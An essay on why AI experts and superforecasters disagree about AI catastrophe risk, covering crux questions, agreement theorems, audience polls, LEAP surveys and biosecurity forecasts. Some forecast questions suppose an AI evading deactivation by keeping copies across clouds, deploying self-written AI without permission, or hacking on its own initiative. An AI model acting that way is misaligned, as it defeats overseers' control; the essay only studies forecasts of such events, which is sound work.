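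The skeptics' median forecast would rise tenfold if the question resolved yes, but they thought that very unlikely. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' value of information (VOI) using the concerned group's probabilities of a yes and the skeptics' own stated reactions, the median VOI rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about what evaluators will find, the skeptics will learn much more from this question than they expect.

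Results varied widely between pairs. For a skeptic at 1.1% and a concerned participant at 30%, who gave the finding chances of 1% and 55%, the question should remove 23% of the disagreement. For some other pairs, it would remove none or add to the disagreement. Several concerned participants thought that a yes could be good news, since it would show that evaluators were doing their job or would push governments to act. The question can also be read in different ways. Evading deactivation could mean keeping spare copies on several cloud services, or it could mean breaking into well-guarded data centers, which is much harder.

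The most divergent crux concerned the five alignment researchers. For its median pair, the expected disagreement rises by 10.33%. The concerned member of that pair gave the researchers' change of mind a 20% chance, and the skeptic gave it 1%. The compromise is about 5%, so the formula gives most weight to the case in which the researchers stay worried and the concerned participant becomes more worried. By the concerned participant's own probabilities, the expected gap in percentage points shouldn't change. Nearly all of the measured divergence comes from the 1% forecast of the skeptic, who called the question irrelevant to the risk.

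### The math question in 2026

At least one of the 2023 cruxes has now come true in substance. The crux was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible" for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting the system. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the skeptics' was 20%.

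On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the system proved two of the Clay institute's four versions of the problem, the two that amount to a disproof. The result fits the crux because a disproof counts as a solution.

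The dispute over credit matters more for the word "responsible". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was made public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models. Some key ideas might therefore have come from people. But as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and it's hard to argue that they contributed nothing essential.

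A second case followed in November, when Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. The hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*) and part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Here the open issue is how much of the key reasoning was Alpöge's and how much was Claude's. Under the crux's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has the final say, and with two such cases it would have little reason to answer no.

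The Riemann proof also comes close, at best, to satisfying a different crux, whether AI could "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. The medians for that crux were 65% and 70%. A verified Lean proof is far longer than 10,000 lines and contains no logical gaps, but one success doesn't establish reliability, and a proof is an unusual kind of program.

Other cruxes need an equally literal reading. The crux called "AI writes AI" requires an AI to write better AI-writing software without being asked and to deploy it without permission, so AI-written code at AI companies wouldn't satisfy it alone, no matter how much there was. The six-month pause requires enforced international agreements, so a voluntary pause by a few companies wouldn't count. The crux about shutting down a power-seeking AI is easier to meet than it sounds, because a developer could meet it by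 disabling a model that cost $10 million after it had hacked something on its own initiative.

At least seven cruxes can't resolve early, because they depend on polls, surveys or statistics from 2030. One is the skeptics' favorite, the question about superforecasters' opinions.

### Do people update as they said they would?

The math result surprised the concerned group more than the skeptics. The concerned group had forecast a 10% chance of a yes, which gives a logarithmic penalty of 2.30, while the skeptics had forecast 20%, which gives 1.61. This is only one question, and the forecasts took ten minutes, but the result goes against the idea that the skeptics were skeptical because they underestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

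Both groups had said in 2023 that the answer would hardly change their forecasts. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was yes and an imputed 23.75% if it was no. The skeptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Williams asks in the subtitle of the article on the Riemann proof whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Both groups' forecasts implied that it would not be.

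The proofs can't show whether the participants still think so. Someone would have to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and ask how much of any change since 2023 was due to the math, because more than three years of other news has also affected their views.

A large change wouldn't necessarily mean they had misjudged themselves, either. $P(U \mid C)$ is an average over all the ways the crux could come true. In 2023, a skeptic might have imagined a mathematician in 2029 getting one crucial idea from a chatbot. News that thousands of AI agents had solved a Millennium problem in four days, more than three years before the deadline, could reasonably change the skeptic's mind more than learning only that the crux had come true.

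Some older evidence suggests that people react differently from how they expect to. During the 2023 project, concerned participants mostly predicted that adopting particular AI policies would change their forecasts little. Three of them then lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent, and it may partly be. But a broad shift in public attention differs from the adoption of five policies from a list, and nobody had asked the participants beforehand how they would react to that shift.

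## Why participants barely moved

Why two groups disagree is a separate question from why they stay apart. Two groups can start far apart because one trusts history and the other trusts theory, then stay there because neither hears anything new. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible sources of the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration: poor engagement, different expectations for the years before 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger rejects poor engagement and short-term expectations, and sees significant evidence for the other two. But most of this concerns why the groups disagreed, not why they barely moved. The explanations for the lack of movement lead to different predictions about who should change their mind and when.

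### Too little contact

Participants may have disagreed because they hadn't properly heard each other, in which case more and better contact should bring them together. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants in the 2022 tournament had never met the arguments about AI extinction, perhaps including "AI experts" who just made robot arms. Peter McCluskey found that he was badly prepared because he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was mostly hype. Another participant complained that most of the worried people had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

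One of Alexander's readers disagreed that the subject takes long to absorb. The reader said the argument that AI could cause human extinction involves no long proofs or difficult physics, so a couple of months should be plenty.

The researchers' main reply was the 2023 collaboration, in which participants had much closer contact but still converged very little. The median skeptic also worked far longer than the median concerned participant, yet the skeptics' median forecast moved less, in both percentage points and log-odds. This is weak evidence against this explanation, because the skeptics spent much of their extra time on their own forecasts and rationales.

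Each group could summarize the other's arguments, but that doesn't prove deep understanding. A skeptic could list instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern without noticing which of their own objections it answers. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. Karger responds that critics can say this about any such project, and he wants to know what the limiting factor is. His response seems fair, because if nobody will say how much contact would be enough, no result can count against the claim that participants had too little. Poor contact may still have mattered in 2022, when the two groups met late and tired.

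### Nothing new to hear

People who already know an argument have no reason to change their forecast when they hear it again. The 2023 skeptics had spent months in the earlier tournament, and the concerned participants had probably heard most of the skeptical arguments in their work.

This could explain why nobody moved, but it can't explain why they were so far apart. A theorem shows what is missing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability if two conditions hold:

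1. They have a *common prior*. Before either of them learned anything, they would have given the same probability to every possibility.
2. Their current probabilities, or *posteriors*, are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

They can come to agree without having the same evidence or telling each other what their evidence is. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ann finds evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so her odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. Ben finds unrelated evidence that is four times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, so his odds fall to 1 to 36, or 2.7%. When Ben says "2.7%", Ann can work out that his evidence divided his odds by four, so she divides hers by four and returns to 10%. Ben reasons the same way from her 31% and also returns to 10%.

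Reaching agreement can take several rounds when the evidence is more complicated. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people who take turns announcing their revised probabilities will eventually agree if each person could have learned only finitely many things.

The participants in these projects exchanged numbers and a great many reasons, and did not agree. At least one assumption must therefore have failed.

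Participants in 2022 at least partly lacked common knowledge of each other's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, so they didn't know those forecasts, let alone know that everyone else knew them. A lack of common knowledge is a less likely explanation in 2023, because 22 people spent eight weeks discussing their forecasts on a shared platform.

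Aumann's result also requires each person to trust how the other reasons. Ann learns from Ben's 2.7% only because she believes he handled his evidence correctly. The skeptic who thought five prominent alignment researchers reasoned "very differently to me" had little to learn from their estimates, even if those estimates were honest.

The common prior is the most doubtful condition. Probability theory has rules for revising a starting probability but few for choosing one, and past cases are a poor guide to an unprecedented event. If two people start far apart, they can share every fact they have and still disagree. So a lack of new arguments explains the result only when combined with another factor, such as different starting assumptions or biased reasoning.

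### Newcomers at a Harvard talk

If familiarity with the arguments keeps people from moving, newcomers should move more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

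Attendees answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before-and-after answers of 89.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
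|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Judging from the totals, the one remaining person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, apparently also raised their estimate. The audience's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38 (p < 0.001). Familiarity had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk, so the better-informed attendees had as much room to move as the newcomers. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

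The study has serious weaknesses. Its authors were the speaker and the moderator, and there was no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it. Kestin and Soares also asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which alone would produce some of the pattern. Because the talk mainly made one side's case, the results can't show whether newcomers respond to good arguments or to whoever is speaking. A persuasive skeptic might have lowered their estimates by just as much.

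Still, the study allows a rough comparison with the 2023 collaboration. If the 2023 participants had answered in Harvard's ranges, only four or five of the 22 would have shown any change between their first and last forecasts, all downward. That is about 20%, close to the shares of Harvard's self-described experts (20%) and well-read attendees (25%) who changed their answers. The comparison is crude because the lowest range covers everything below 5% and would have hidden every change among the skeptics. But it does not suggest that the 2023 participants were unusually stubborn for people who already knew the subject.

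### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to the precedents each side began with. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the harm that has often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. By that reasoning, humanity is in trouble as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people.

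Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a *reference class*, and facts about AI alone don't determine which one is right. A concerned participant with the alias Wesley argued that when several reference classes suggest different probabilities, people should at least doubt extremely confident starting points. That is a good argument against a forecast of one in a million, but it doesn't help people choose between starting at 1% and starting at 20%.

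Some parts of these assumptions can be checked. For example, the concerned participant who looked into how *Homo sapiens* had treated related species became less worried.

The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and such differences compound with each step. If an argument has five steps and someone gives each an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole argument has a 33% chance. At 50% per step, it has a 3% chance. Stella, another concerned participant, said the skeptics' objection was that long lines of reasoning without direct evidence are often wrong.

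This difference in trust may not have caused the disagreement, though. One reader of the report pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while people who expect continuity can cite the historical record. Being worried may therefore lead people to rely on theory, rather than the other way around.

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examined a different group, people who discussed AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers used several language models to break the arguments into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. "Doomers" and "boomers" did not differ much in their moral values. Their dispute about existential risk rested on different beliefs about causes, roughly whether complex systems behave as people design them to or develop behavior that nobody designed. The paper also links the dispute to different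 views of how limited human reasoning is. People who argue on podcasts may not resemble forecasters, but their dispute is close to the one Rosenberg and colleagues describe over whether society would respond adequately to dangerous AI.

Karger notes that people's forecasts of different risks were correlated in the 2022 tournament, which might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. If the dispute were only about AI, people's forecasts of nuclear war should be only weakly related to their forecasts of AI catastrophe.

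People with different starting assumptions can still disagree after interpreting new evidence identically. To move someone from the skeptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A concerned person at 20% who agreed about the strength of that evidence would move to 98%, so the two would remain as far apart in log-odds as before.

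This is the best-supported explanation for the size of the gap, although much of the support comes from the reasons participants gave, and people can be wrong about why they believe something. It doesn't by itself explain why participants barely moved. If the debate had contained strong evidence that both sides accepted, both should have moved in the same direction, whatever their starting points.

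### What someone at 0.1% can expect

Part of the skeptics' lack of movement follows from arithmetic. Let $p$ be a person's forecast today and $Q$ the forecast they will hold later, which they don't yet know. If their beliefs are coherent, $p$ must equal the average of the values they expect $Q$ to take. Since $Q$ is never negative, for any threshold $q$,

$$p = E[Q] \ge q \times P(Q \ge q),$$

$$\text{so}\quad P(Q \ge q) \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

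Someone who currently forecasts 0.1% therefore has at most a $0.1/1 = 10\%$ chance of forecasting 1% or more on a given future date.

In 2023, nine of the 11 skeptics started below 1%. (The one whose forecast never changed must have been at about 0.5%, judging by the group's average.) Their individual limits add up to about 1.5, so their own forecasts implied that no more than one or two of them should be expected to finish at 1% or higher. One did, going from 0.4% to 1.1%. Coherent people with the skeptics' starting forecasts would have predicted that the group would not become much more worried.

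That explanation doesn't apply to the concerned group. If we apply the same reasoning to the probability that no catastrophe happens, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% can coherently give up to a 76% chance of ending at 1% or below, but none of the 11 ended that low.

The formula is only a partial defense of the skeptics, because it restricts only what people can expect to happen to their forecasts. If 0.1% was a bad forecast to begin with, good arguments could have moved many skeptics past 1%, to their own surprise. The formula also rules out only the expectation of frequent large increases. A skeptic at 0.1% could coherently expect large falls in log-odds, for example with a 90% chance of dropping to almost zero and a 10% chance of rising to 1%.

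### Motives, teams and missing feedback

If Karger and colleagues are right that people look more freely for confirming evidence when a result is unlikely to embarrass them soon, the same people should converge on questions that resolve within months and keep disagreeing on questions about 2100. The 2022 tournament produced too little data on its shorter-range questions to test this.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2014) describes how scoring is supposed to put pressure on people to reassess their views when their side keeps losing. This pressure builds faster in a tournament than in ordinary debate, where people can easily explain away failed forecasts. A question about 2100 removes that pressure because the forecasts can't be scored for decades.

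Scores also can't create pressure unless one group does worse than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the tournament's resolved questions. Some individual results should have been uncomfortable. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. But by then the debate had been over for almost three years.

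Starting in teams drawn from their own group may have made it harder for participants to converge. In an experiment published in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After talking to like-minded people, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The 2022 tournament also had people debate within their own group before they met the other one, and the superforecasters became more skeptical about AI as the tournament went on. No teams were mixed from the start, so nobody can tell whether the order mattered.

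On the question about AI extinction, 88 superforecasters answered but only 27 AI experts did. One participant suspected that being outnumbered also put mild peer pressure on the experts, who did lower their estimates.

The 2023 results don't fit very well with a simpler motive that many people suspect, which is that AI safety researchers have built careers on the danger and would find it painful to decide that it was small. Every concerned participant who changed their forecast lowered it. Superforecasters may also have something to lose, because they have a reputation for sober judgment and predicting the end of the world could feel like a threat to it.

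No one in either project varied the feedback, the teams or the social pressure, so motivated reasoning remains plausible and largely untested.

### Who takes part

Organizers may also have picked people who were unlikely to move. The 2023 skeptics had kept their estimates low through months of debate in 2022. For the concerned side, the organizers looked for participants who could present their views clearly, which favors people who have already thought those views through.

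One reader argued that selecting skeptics can't be the main reason participants barely moved. The superforecasters of 2022 were not chosen for skepticism, and they were hardly persuaded either. In 2023, more skeptical superforecasters had better discussions and still didn't move. The reader concluded that the 2022 group probably wouldn't have moved with better discussions either.

The argument has a gap because critics can blame the 2022 result on poor discussions and the 2023 result on selection, and neither project rules out both explanations. To do that, organizers would need to repeat the close contact of 2023 with participants they had not chosen for their views. Those participants might well move more, since the 2023 recruitment left out the people who were still open to persuasion.

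Research on ordinary citizens suggests as much. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought together a representative sample of more than 500 American voters for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in moderated groups and questioned experts. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. They had strong party loyalties, but few had spent months studying the policies. They also had something new to learn, so the result fits the "nothing new" and selection explanations equally well.

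### Whether they should have converged

A debate can succeed without changing the medians if it shows what the two sides disagree about, as the survey on the next 1,000 years did. Organizers could easily make forecasters converge by paying them to match each other or by keeping them together until they agreed, but that would not make anyone more accurate. If one group was right at the start, compromising would make its forecasts worse.

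But the skeptics' final numbers are hard to reconcile with humility about long-term forecasting. By the inequality above, a skeptic at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever concluding that the risk is 20% or more, so the median skeptic had to be at least 99.4% sure of never coming around to the concerned group's view. Yet many participants stressed how little anyone can know about the distant future, and the skeptic with the alias Gus called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable".

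Skeptics can reply that many groups have predicted the end of the world, and that anyone who gave each of them a 5% chance of being right would have to be almost certain of disaster. The strength of this reply depends on whether the concerned group resembles those earlier groups or has better evidence, which is again a question about reference classes.

The concerned participants can admit doubt more easily than the skeptics can. Someone at 20% can consistently think that the skeptics are probably right, as long as the remaining possibilities are bad enough. This doesn't make 20% the better forecast.

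### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing projects can't separate these explanations because they changed several things at once. A better design would recruit forecasters and technical specialists without asking what they think about AI risk. Half would be newcomers to the arguments and half would know them well. The organizers would then randomly assign everyone to one of four conditions for eight weeks:

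- *Wait:* forecast at the beginning and end, with no reading or discussion.
- *Read:* study the best essays from both sides alone.
- *Debate:* read the same essays and have weekly calls with someone who disagrees.
- *Debate with scores:* do all of this, and also forecast AI events that resolve within weeks, with everyone's results visible to the others.

An extra group of people with strong published views would go straight into the debate condition. Beforehand, everyone would answer questions about how fast societies change and how far they trust long arguments, using examples unrelated to AI. They would also estimate how likely their final forecasts were to be above or below certain values.

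| Explanation | What the organizers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too little contact | Debaters converge more than readers, even among people who know the arguments |
| Nothing new | Newcomers move after reading or debating; well-informed people barely move in either case |
| Different starting assumptions | Answers to the non-AI questions predict where people start and how they react to the same essays |
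| Arithmetic | People with very low forecasts rarely make large upward moves, and do so about as often as they predicted |
| Motivated reasoning without feedback | Debaters with visible scores converge more than debaters without them |
| Selection | People with published views move less than equally well-informed people without them |

The waiting group would show how much the news alone changed people's forecasts.

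Testing the role of group identity would require another comparison, between people who meet like-minded forecasters first and people who start in mixed teams. Chen's (2023) undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, which Tetlock and Clark supervised, tested a related comparison and could be a starting point.

All this would take about 540 people, more than three times as many as in the 2022 tournament. Individual changes in the 2023 collaboration had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds, leaving out one typing error and one skeptic who raised a tiny forecast a hundredfold. With that much variation, a comparison would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect as large as a move from 25% to 20%. There would be nine groups, made up of newcomers and well-informed people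 in each of the four conditions, plus the group with published views. The study would really need more than 540 people, because those who debate each other influence each other's answers, so their answers aren't fully independent. If the budget allowed only one comparison, newcomers against well-informed people in the debate condition would be a good choice. It would need about 120 participants and would retest the most interesting Harvard result with both sides represented.

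## Panels whose forecasts moved when the evidence changed

In other hybrid panels, experts and superforecasters answer the same questions with little or no debate. Some organizers asked their panels again months later, after AI had advanced or a relevant experiment had finished, and found that the forecasts had moved. These panels differ from the debates of 2022 and 2023 in too many other ways to show that events, unlike arguments, persuade people.

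### LEAP's monthly surveys

LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult. Panelists get new questions every month. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, whereas the median skeptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on a single subject.

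Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed from the start. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement in LEAP is between individuals rather than professions. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. This happened in September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes proof.

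LEAP is therefore poorly suited to showing whether two opposing groups converge, because its experts never disagreed with the superforecasters as much as the AI specialists of 2022 did.

### One question, nine months apart

In spring 2026, the organizers repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It uses a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

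| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often thought "technology of the decade" was the likeliest level. By 2026, they had moved to "technology of the century", which was already the experts' usual choice.

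These averages mask individual changes in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so the difference between the two groups' average rises (0.19) has a standard error of about 0.13. By this rough calculation, both groups probably became more impressed by AI, but the narrowing of the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

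Superforecasters may have had more to correct than AI experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

Some forecasts by LEAP's panelists also failed quickly. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

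The averages don't show which news changed whose mind. The spring survey also came before the year's biggest mathematical results. Asking the question again now would be informative, especially if put to the experts who had thought a Millennium Prize solution unlikely.

### Near agreement about AGI and disasters

The same spring survey included the question of when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. Like the experts, the superforecasters thought this 80% likely before 2100. Assuming it happens, their median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. By contrast, in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The definitions and the people were different, so superforecasters have not necessarily changed their minds.

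The superforecasters also expected faster progress in software. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 among experts. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

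In the next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP's organizers asked about disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

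Experts' forecasts of a much larger catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI develops. The organizers asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

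| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to those from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12% for almost the same event. This suggests that a person who changed their mind only about the next few years of AI progress could move most of the way from one 2022 group's forecast to the other's. The similarity may be a coincidence, though, since nobody in 2022 had to assume a particular speed of AI progress.

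### A capability that arrived years early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about AI and epidemics. They forecast the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

The organizers then asked how that forecast would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. One was that AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. Under that assumption, the median expert's forecast rose fivefold, to 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for the generalists.

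The median respondent expected AI to reach that standard only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study. The respondents did not know that the nonprofit SecureBio was already testing AI systems against it. In April 2025, it became known that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists.

The experts had forecast the risk of a human-caused pandemic if AI passed the test, but nobody asked them again after it did. TIME's report that such pandemics could now be five times as likely as a year earlier was based on those earlier forecasts. Someone who put the epidemic risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026 could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing by then (0.3 divided by 1.5). An early pass would have surprised them, and they may have expected it to come with many other alarming developments.

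A later survey suggests that the new capability did not raise people's estimates as predicted. Some time after August 2025, months after the o3 result, the institute asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, when the predicted increase would have put it around 1.5%.

This doesn't prove that the original experts misjudged themselves. The second panel was a different group that included more superforecasters, and some of its members may not have heard about the virology result. AI companies were also adding safeguards, which the 2025 experts had expected to help a great deal. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers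 of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The experts may also be unrepresentative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post on the available surveys, notes that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 study and only 3% completed it. The organizers had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to do that may be unusually worried about the subject, though a median of 0.3% is not alarmist.

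### When the laboratory results came in

The later survey covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes what these 77 people predicted about a laboratory trial and how they reacted to its results.

A nonprofit called Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. They had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. The success rates for completing all three were:

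| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The superforecasters came closest, although with groups this small their advantage over the experts wasn't significant either.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts narrowed noticeably.

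This is the clearest case of a hybrid panel responding to a specific piece of evidence, and the forecasts moved in a sensible direction. However, the participants had also seen each other's forecasts before they answered again, so those at the extremes may have moved toward the middle because of the trial, because they noticed they were outliers, or both.

There is slight evidence that the trial was not the main cause of the changes. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results and so presumably had the least to learn from them. Six of the 15 (40%) lowered their outbreak forecasts, the same share as in the whole group. If surprise had caused most of the changes, we would expect these people to have changed their forecasts less often, but 15 people are too few to settle the matter.

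The panel also said it would raise its median outbreak forecast from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. But the median forecast was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. As with many of the cruxes from 2023, participants said they would react strongly to an outcome they did not expect.

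### Cybersecurity

Hybrid panels have published much less about AI and cybersecurity. The closest to a common forecast comes from LEAP, which asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The figures cover all cybercrime, and many panelists expected deepfakes and personalized fraud to cause much of the increase, so the forecasts are weak evidence about whether AI can break into a well-defended network.

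More specific forecasts require people who understand both AI and cyberattacks, and few people do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks attacks into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each one. Its researchers used the IDEA protocol with human experts for only one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, they ran a Delphi exercise with language models in place of the experts. This saves a lot of work, but the simulated experts may share the same blind spots, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

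Superforecasters could help to fill the gap if their skill carries over. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that good generalists can compete with specialists on some estimates, but that nobody yet knows whether they can usefully judge how much an AI capability helps with a particular step in a cyberattack.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes weekly forecasts of cyber risk, described in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). All of these forecasts come from AI models, so they can't show how human experts and superforecasters respond to new evidence about hacking.

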